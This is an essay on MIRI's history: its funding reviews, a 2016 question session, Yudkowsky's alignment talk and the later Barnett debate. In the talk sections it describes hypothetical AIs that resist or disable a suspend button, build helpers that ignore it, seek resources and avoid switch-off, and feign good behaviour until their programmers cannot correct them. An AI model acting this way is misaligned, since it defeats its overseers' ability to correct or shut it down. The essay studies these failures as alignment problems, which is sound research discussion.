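By the time of the session, Open Philanthropy had produced the kind of assessment Fritz had asked for, and it was unflattering. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for its best recent results and received five, all from the agent foundations agenda. Its four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the written papers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential and not yet written up, so only two people assessed it, from a presentation. One of them was Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, who also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda.

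The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the paper on machine-checked self-reference as the clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

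Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, having decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year. It wanted to recognise MIRI's early work describing the alignment problem and to pay for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It was also unsure of its own judgement. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

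Gregory Lewis, a doctor active in effective altruism, missed the session and posted his objections under Soares's fundraising post. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was somewhat harsh, but he was troubled that such a careful review had left Open Philanthropy unconvinced. He also thought the indirect signs of quality, such as academic endorsements and collaborations, were too limited for an organisation spending $2 million a year.

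Soares replied that the papers were poorly suited to such a review. He had told Open Philanthropy in advance that he gave one paper an 8 per cent chance of impressing outside reviewers and another a 20 per cent chance. The proofs were fairly easy, and one had taken less than a week. He thought the achievement was noticing that two natural approaches to logical uncertainty conflict, one of the insights behind logical induction. Lewis was not persuaded. He thought MIRI looked "more like a mystical tradition than a research group" if it could not convince Dewey, who had worked with it before.

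Soares's low forecasts show that he wasn't making excuses after the fact, but not that the work was good. If reviewers would have been unimpressed whether or not MIRI was making progress, as MIRI had also predicted, then their verdict is weak evidence, and outsiders have little to judge the work by except MIRI's own opinion. Soares accepted part of the blame, saying he had overestimated how many concepts he and Dewey shared. He had also answered questions about which specific failures the research would prevent, when he should have explained that MIRI didn't choose its problems that way.

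Lewis bet Carl Shulman, a former MIRI researcher, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. Lewis lost, and the money went to MIRI. Open Philanthropy raised its grant to $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017), largely because one outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now thought there was a stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2.65 million, and another $7.7 million followed in 2020.

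A layman could therefore use indirect evidence to decide whether MIRI was worth betting on, but not whether its research was right. A layman using Bensinger's method in 2017 would have added one enthusiastic expert to the list, but couldn't have told whether that expert had seen something the others had missed.

### Odds of success

One questioner recalled that MIRI used to describe its chance of success as "medium" and asked for an update. Soares, answering for MIRI (2016), explained that the word came from old arguments about Pascal's mugging, where even 1 per cent counts as medium because it is far too large to ignore. He thought humanity as a whole had a fairly low chance of success, with wide error bars. He said MIRI's own odds of ensuring that the first AGI designs were easy to align were not "stellar", but he was comfortable putting them above 1 per cent.

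If MIRI's work had a 1 per cent chance of preventing human extinction, twenty years of it at the 2016 budget of about $1.75 million a year would cost about 50 cents per life saved. Soares's 1 per cent was an estimate of something narrower, though, since designs that are easy to align might still end up misaligned, and other researchers might have found them without MIRI. He also didn't explain where the number came from, so it would not have satisfied a donor who distrusted invented numbers.

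He was more specific about what would make him give up. He would think MIRI less important if he became convinced that universities and companies would do all the necessary alignment research. He might leave if he learned that MIRI's research path was doomed and that its skills were not worth redirecting elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen gave similar conditions. Soares had also said earlier that he would lose confidence in MIRI's approach if five years passed without a result as good as logical induction. That condition is clear enough, although MIRI's own researchers would judge whether a result was good enough to meet it.

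Taylor agreed with Open Philanthropy that there was a better than 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. She and her co-authors had designed the machine learning agenda for a scenario in which AGI arrived in about 20 years and resembled deep learning. The advisers expected the older agenda to help least in that scenario. When another reader asked why a group that prided itself on neglected research was moving into machine learning, she replied that the particular problems she had chosen were neglected too. She added that work aimed at an early AGI deserved extra weight because an early arrival would leave less time for safety research.

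### The reception of logical induction

Soares said MIRI's best result had raised his confidence in the institute's methods, but that it "isn't that big a result" and was not a tool for aligning actual systems. Benson-Tilsen was more enthusiastic and gave a technical reason. A reasoning system that proved "if my future self proves a statement, the statement is true" would be inconsistent. A logical inductor can believe the weaker claim that if its future self is confident of a statement, the statement is *probably* true. This gives a machine a way to trust its own later reasoning, which was a goal of MIRI's earlier work on self-reference.

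A questioner asked for "crisp predictions" of how the paper would be received. One of the researchers, probably Taylor, compared it with AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power. The researcher gave a 70 per cent chance that, among machine learning researchers who already thought AIXI a useful theory and who spent a couple of hours on the new paper, at least 40 per cent would find logical induction at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. The researcher also expected about half of mathematicians interested in both Bayesian probability and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to find it "quite an interesting" result.

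The forecast has precise numbers, but checking it would require surveying a small, self-selected group. The researcher expected little interest from machine learning researchers who didn't care for this kind of theory. The early signs of a good reception were also not all independent of MIRI. One was the discussion on a mathematics blog, and Soares confirmed to Lewis that Yuan, who wrote the post, had been an unpaid intern at MIRI and had since tutored its staff.

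Bensinger said that MIRI was submitting the paper for publication and aimed to appear more often at venues like the leading AI conference that had accepted two of its papers that year. The same questioner had asked whether MIRI still believed, as Yudkowsky apparently had in 2008, that critics who complained about its lack of peer review would only find another objection if its work were peer reviewed. Bensinger did not address this. He said MIRI was holding the session on the forum rather than on Reddit because effective altruists shared many of its assumptions, so "we can take a lot of stuff for granted here".

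### Outreach and OpenAI

Bensinger estimated, by "eyeballing it", that MIRI spent about six hours on research for every hour of outreach. Outreach was probably growing in absolute terms but shrinking as a share of its work. Compared with 2013, staff spent more of their outreach time talking to AI research groups and less spreading ideas among intellectuals and futurists.

Bensinger had mixed feelings about OpenAI, then less than a year old. He described it as mainly an organisation for advancing AI, though unusually interested in long-term safety, and said that MIRI saw its people as collaborators. He thought OpenAI was better placed to persuade sceptics that the risk was serious, which made MIRI more confident about scaling back its own outreach. But he also thought that another leading laboratory created more opportunities for conflicts and arms races, and that more money for AI research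 would bring AGI closer. He hoped that OpenAI, as a nonprofit with a stated interest in cooperation, might become a mediator between the leading groups. It instead became one of the main competitors, which was closer to the danger he had identified.

### Whose values?

One reader asked whose values a friendly AGI should learn, and was repelled by the idea of averaging everyone's values, because that would include those of ISIS militants. Bensinger first said that MIRI was trying to make it technically possible to align an AGI with its operators' interests at all, not to settle whose values it should learn. He thought early systems should put off hard moral questions as far as possible.

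He thought coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was a plausible guess for the distant future. CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. When another reader asked about its official status, Bensinger called it a "vaguely plausible informal goal" that would be very hard to implement. He said the first AGI systems should have much more modest aims.

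He gave several reasons for including even the militants. Their welfare counts, whatever their moral views. More knowledge tends to make people less religious, so the views that worried the questioner might disappear in the extrapolation. Extremists might also accept the procedure, since each side in a moral dispute expects that more evidence would prove it right. Finally, including everyone is easier to settle on than any shorter list, because if the designers exclude anyone, they will be tempted to exclude others, and people will fight over who gets in.

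The argument about exclusion is the strongest, because it holds even if the militants have nothing to teach anyone about ethics. Two of the other arguments are in tension, because a religious militant who learned that the designers expected extrapolation to eliminate his faith would have good reason to reject the procedure.

Bensinger preferred a still wider stopping place, the CEV of all sentient beings. A reader worried about animals had asked whether "human-friendly" AI would care about them, and he called "human interests" a poor choice of words. He was pretty sure that everyone at MIRI thought all sentient life mattered, including any sentient machines. But Yudkowsky believed that relatively few animal species have any subjective experience, while Bensinger and others thought more did. Bensinger treated this as a factual disagreement that science might resolve. Until it does, people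 will disagree about which beings "all sentient beings" includes, so it is a less obvious place to stop than he suggested.

A lawyer proposed the legal system as a ready-made record of human morality that machines could learn from. MIRI replied that such records are useful, but that the hard part is building a system that learns the intended lesson from them and accepts correction while it is still learning.

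### Laboratories, laws and the turn to public warning

MIRI did not reply to some of the most practical questions in the thread. Readers asked how its plans dealt with people who deliberately misuse AI, what it would do if it had credible evidence that Google would build AGI within five years, and what the second-best option would be if strong AI were a year away and the alignment problem were still unsolved.

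Bourgon answered a question about whether MIRI, if it found the right way to build a safe AGI, would send the method to every developer, build the system itself or ask for a law. He said the choice would depend on the results, and on whether publishing them might also help someone build a dangerous system. But MIRI had good relations with many of the leading teams, most of which he considered fairly safety-conscious, and he expected them to adopt tools that clearly worked. "AI scientists tend to be reasonable people," he wrote. A law requiring every AGI to be built in a certain way did not seem feasible to him. He said that ideally the world would coordinate, perhaps through a single joint project.

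This plan depended on having tools to offer. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017, which was newer than the session's two agendas, had "largely failed". Bourgon, by then chief executive, quoted him in January 2024 when he announced that MIRI would probably prioritise policy and communications over research. Bourgon now thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time. The public and policymakers had also taken the danger more seriously after ChatGPT than MIRI had expected, which made government action look less hopeless. MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that governments might agree to "hit the brakes" on frontier AI for a very long time.

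The law Bourgon dismissed in 2016 would have told developers how to build AGI, which requires somebody to know how. A halt requires no such knowledge, though it does require governments to detect and stop anyone who carries on. His change of position on legislation was therefore not a simple reversal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for MIRI's governance team, sets out a draft agreement that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. MIRI had changed more in whom it hoped to persuade, since Bourgon was relying on the good sense of AI developers in 2016 and by 2024 MIRI wanted governments to stop them. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a footnote to his announcement. She thought research was still MIRI's greater strength and expected more in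 the short term from influencing decision-makers at the laboratories, which was close to Bourgon's position in 2016.

MIRI changed its strategy more than its way of communicating. In 2016, Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and believed that this had put some mainstream researchers off the subject. MIRI (2024) adopted bluntness as a policy. Its communications manager reported that several people had advised more diplomacy, but rejected the advice, arguing that other groups were already softening the message and that only the full message would produce strong enough laws. The same plan ruled out investing in protests, although by 2026 the newsletter was inviting subscribers to a march.

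During its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI (2025) told donors that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research. This description omits the outreach years before 2013. The campaign raised $3.4 million of the $6 million MIRI had hoped for, including matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported another $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

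## What did Yudkowsky's published talk teach, and how was it read later?

Bensinger's newsletters and answers were mostly for readers who already accepted that alignment was hard. Yudkowsky explained why it was hard in a talk at Stanford University on 5 May 2016. MIRI's page for the talk, Yudkowsky's *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), has the video, the slides, a full transcript with the audience's questions, and a reading list. MIRI posted an abridged transcript, *AI Alignment*, on its blog on 28 December under Yudkowsky's name. MIRI credited no editor on either page, and Bensinger appears only in the reading list, for his post on AI speeding up AI research.

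Yudkowsky gave a shorter version of the talk at New York University on 14 October, two days after the question session. In his notes, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (2016), he recommended CEV as a target for "the second AI ever built". Bensinger had just made a similar point to the forum, saying that the first systems should have far more modest aims. The modest aim in the Stanford abstract was to get an arbitrarily powerful agent to put one strawberry on a plate safely.

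### Filling a cauldron

Yudkowsky began with utility functions, which give every outcome a score. An agent with a utility function picks the action with the highest average score. He argued that any agent that avoids certain obvious mistakes will behave as if it had one. Most people, for instance, prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a coin toss in front of it. Someone with both preferences will pay a penny before the toss to switch to the $5 million gamble and, if the coin lands heads, another penny to switch back.

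Yudkowsky's main example came from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water. In his version, a robot has to fill a cauldron, and its utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey's function has many more terms. A flooded workshop subtracts 10 points, a funny result adds 0.2, and somebody's death subtracts 1,000 or more. The missing terms would make no difference if the robot could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, but they matter once it can also keep pouring.

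The robot keeps pouring because it can never be certain that the cauldron is full. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure, and another bucket would make it 99.9 per cent sure. Pouring that bucket raises the robot's expected score by 0.009, and a flood wouldn't lower its score, so it pours. If the same bucket had a 1 per cent chance of flooding the workshop, Mickey would expect to lose 0.1 points from the risk of a flood, about eleven times the 0.009 he would expect to gain.

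An obvious repair is to subtract a penalty for the robot's impact on the world, but this requires a definition of impact. Yudkowsky first tried counting the things an action disturbs. This works until the robot learns about gravity, because moving its arm pulls very slightly on the moon, and so every action disturbs everything. He then tried measuring how far each particle ends up from where it would have been if the robot had done nothing. A robot with that penalty might cure a patient's cancer but make sure the patient died anyway, to keep the death statistics unchanged.

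### The suspend button

Mickey could also fit a button that suspends the robot. This is a simple version of the corrigibility problem, and the talk goes through three attempts to solve it.

In the first, the robot scores 1 for a full cauldron while the button is off, and 1 for suspending itself safely once the button is on. If it expects to fill the cauldron with probability 0.95 and to suspend itself with probability 0.999, it does better with the button pressed, so it will press the button or try to get someone else to. If suspension is less likely to succeed than filling the cauldron, it will keep people away from the button.

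The second attempt adds a correction, θ, to the score for suspension:

θ = (best expected score for filling) − (best expected score for suspending)

With the same numbers, θ is 0.95 − 0.999 = −0.049, so the robot expects 0.95 whether or not the button is pressed. It has no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to keep it working. Suppose it cuts the wire and can no longer suspend itself. Its best score for suspending drops to 0, θ rises to 0.95, and the total is still 0.95. The correction cancels the effect of whatever the robot does to the button, so the robot behaves as if the cauldron were its only concern. It might also build helpers that ignore the button.

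The third attempt is to look for a plan that is best given how likely the button is to be pressed under that plan. Often no such plan exists. A patched version has solutions, but Yudkowsky called them odd and told the audience, "It is an open problem."

Anyone can check on paper that the failures are real, but they are failures of agents that maximise an explicit score. The argument about pennies supports only the claim that a capable agent will act *as if* it had such a score. It doesn't follow that engineers will build the agent by writing a score down.

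### Why Yudkowsky expected difficulty

Yudkowsky argued that good goals don't come automatically with intelligence, because a system can search equally well for ways to make paperclips, diamonds or anything else it can score. Most goals also share their early steps, just as trips to Toronto and Tokyo both start with a ride to the airport. Whatever its goal, an AI will do better if it has more resources and computing power and nobody switches it off.

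He then told a fable, which he said was not meant as the most likely outcome. Programmers build an AGI to produce smiles, and at first it can do so only by making people happy. After an upgrade it suggests giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. After another upgrade it sees that it could alter brains to produce their own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. It also understands that the programmers would object and rewrite its goal, so it behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it.

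A patch tends to push the system to the nearest thing still allowed. A separate problem is that hard optimisation leads to strange extremes. For example, the easiest way to make a vast number of smiles may be to make them microscopic. People are also bad at predicting these extremes. At an early Singularity Summit, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise how far it can compress data about its environment, since science and art both do this. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the best way to score highly was to build a device that encrypts long strings of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

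Testing doesn't solve the problem, because an upgrade changes what the system can do. Yudkowsky compared relying on earlier tests to drawing balls from one barrel, working out the mix of colours, and then reaching into a different barrel. He also compared alignment to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot retrieve for repair if its receiver fails.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that some of the disasters require an AI that can model its programmers, which was far beyond the systems of 2016, and that others require one that is smarter than people. Audiences objected most to the idea that AI might improve very quickly, but he thought most of the disasters didn't depend on that.

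The fable is hard to test because its AI gives itself away once, when it suggests heroin, and then looks well behaved until nobody can stop it. Good behaviour from a weaker system is therefore little evidence against the story, which became important when such a system arrived.

### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, should have made Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger more optimistic. Many readers took him to mean that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, though he had denied this several times in the post. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and had always thought that making it care was a further problem.

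Barnett defined value specification as producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person would. A machine that understands human values doesn't necessarily provide this, because it may lie about them or say nothing. But anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer, and it generally followed instructions as people meant them. Barnett concluded that specification was turning out to be easier than MIRI had suggested, although making an AI care about human values might still be hard.

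Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations. Barnett had cited the smile fable as evidence that MIRI saw badly specified goals as a main reason for difficulty. Bensinger pointed out that the AI in the fable discusses heroin with its programmers in English and knows what they want. He thought Yudkowsky had chosen smiles because it is easy to see how such a simple goal goes wrong. He also thought more complicated goals go wrong when a system optimises them hard enough.

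Barnett also quoted Soares's statement, in a paper on value learning, that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Bensinger took this to be about engineers finding the part of an AI that represents a person's preferences and connecting it to the AI's goals. The connection would have to survive changes in how the AI models the world. For example, if engineers define "diamond" in terms of carbon atoms, and the AI later models matter as protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find anything that matches the definition.

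Soares had used the cauldron again in a 2017 talk, and called the flood "pretty realistic" as fiction about AI goes. Bensinger said the example was meant to show that even a small task is hard to state as something to maximise, not that a robot might misunderstand the word "fill". He conceded that the example "might not be very useful" given the confusion.

He also conceded that MIRI's use of "value specification" had probably been "needlessly confusing". Its staff had reluctantly adopted the term in 2014 for the part of the alignment problem that would remain once someone could make an AI reliably maximise diamonds, and they thought this part was fairly small. Barnett had also cited "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", an essay Bensinger wrote before he joined MIRI. Barnett observed that its genie cares too much about the function its programmers wrote, and ignores only what they intended.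 Bensinger agreed, and said the essay wrongly suggested that someone could write such a function by hand.

Barnett's best quotation came from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained alignment concepts. The writer, presumably Yudkowsky, said we would ideally want a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns our true notion of value, and that this "probably solves the whole problem". Barnett quoted the passage again when Bensinger said MIRI had never considered such a function an important part of alignment.

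### Yudkowsky and Soares reply

In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. Barnett immediately pointed out that this answered a claim he had disowned. More usefully, Yudkowsky argued that the complexity of human values matters because a large amount of information has to end up in the AI's *preferences*, and there is no reliable way to put it there. It doesn't make values hard for an AI to learn about. Each additional bit needed to describe the values halves the chance of getting them right by luck.

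Another commenter suggested an answer for Barnett, which he accepted: the AI's preferences no longer need to contain all that information, because a very short instruction, "ask GPT what is good", will do. A defender of MIRI's position replied that "phone a random person and ask" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model can answer thousands of questions a second and read everything relevant first, and a person on the phone can't. But good advice doesn't help if the AI isn't motivated to follow it.

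According to one reply, apparently Bensinger's, preferences are much harder to instil than knowledge because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. Training corrects an AI with mistaken beliefs about physics because it makes bad predictions, but an AI that is indifferent to human welfare can predict just as well as one that cares. A critic objected that engineers choose what to reward, so they can punish bad behaviour as easily as bad predictions. The answer was that an AI with some unrelated goal might realise that behaving well serves that goal for now, and would then earn exactly the same rewards as an AI that really cared. The smile fable makes the same point about a written utility function instead of training. The critic expected increasingly detailed feedback to shape the AI's motives as well as its behaviour, and the exchange doesn't settle who is right.

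Soares denied that GPT-4's ethical answers had surprised him. He recalled telling people from an AI company in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. In his view, the hard part of specification was picking out something that would still be good after a superintelligence had pursued it with all its power, and answers to everyday dilemmas don't identify such a thing. He also thought specification was the smaller problem, and that at least 80 per cent of the difficulty lay in aiming an AI at any chosen target at all.

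### What the old texts support

Barnett was right that MIRI had presented specification as a serious difficulty. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky first explains the flood by saying that the robot's function doesn't match Mickey's, and he said the robot "might be only slightly advanced". A reader could fairly conclude that modest systems would flood workshops too, but GPT-4 would almost certainly have stopped pouring. In the abstract of an early version of *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares likewise warned that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". The later abstract, which he quoted in his defence, emphasises machines that understand their designers but still don't act as intended. He wrote it years before GPT-4, so he had not invented the point afterwards, but the early version is closer to Barnett's reading.

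MIRI was right that ordinary human judgement was not the standard it had in mind. The standard in the Arbital passage is our true values "in all its glory", and the failures in the Stanford talk come from strong optimisation, which a chatbot's answers don't test. Bourgon's review of 2015 independently supports Bensinger's claim that specification was a minor part of the problem, because it had already listed specification as a low priority. But most people who watched the talk would have remembered the broom and would not have read Bourgon's review.

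GPT-4 was therefore good evidence against the cauldron as a picture of how ordinary AI systems fail, but weak evidence about superintelligence. Bensinger also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science, and said this changed some of their models of AI. If AI can understand instructions years before it becomes dangerous, researchers have time to use that ability in safety work. Bensinger agreed that this opened some new directions, but he didn't think it solved the main problem.

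### Later rounds

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a 2007 essay that Barnett had quoted. In the essay, someone wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a device that grants wishes literally can do this in ways that kill her. Yudkowsky wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay, that its example did not involve an AI, and that the essay was only about how much information human values contain. One LessWrong reader found this implausible, and another said he would keep reading the essay as a parable about AI.

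Barnett replied that he had never read the essay in the way Yudkowsky described, and the two argued again that October. Yudkowsky's new objection was that a function has to take some physical form, such as a person pressing a button, so nobody can connect it directly to an AI. A capable AI might discover that drugging the person or seizing the button produces the same signal. Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control, partly because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. By this point they were disagreeing less about the old texts than about whether supervision can keep up with a more capable system.

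A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but regretted his careless wording. He restated the argument without the history, saying that people on LessWrong around 2015 had commonly worried about an AI that would follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, and that language models don't usually behave like that.

### The explanation after language models

Yudkowsky and Soares published a book-length version of their case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. On the book's website, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* addresses a question close to Barnett's. According to the answer, human concepts may get "tangled up" in whatever drives an AI, and some drives loosely related to them might even survive as it grows into a superintelligence. But the answer holds that a loose relation is not enough, because "caring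 in exactly the right way is a narrow target", and most near misses still end badly for people.

The target was just as narrow in 2016, and the talk's second concern was a system that changes once it leaves its training environment. The programmer who writes the wrong utility function no longer fits. Mickey could read the broom's instructions and see what he had left out, but a language model gets its drives from training, and nobody can read them off its code. A comment in the 2023 thread, probably Yudkowsky's, called the arrival of AI through deep learning "a huge update against alignment success" for this reason, and counted the usefulness of language models as a small update the other way.

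Barnett's evidence has less force against this version, which doesn't assume that people will fail to write down human values. It relies much more on the claim that rewarding good behaviour during training will not reliably produce good motives. Researchers can study that claim in existing systems.
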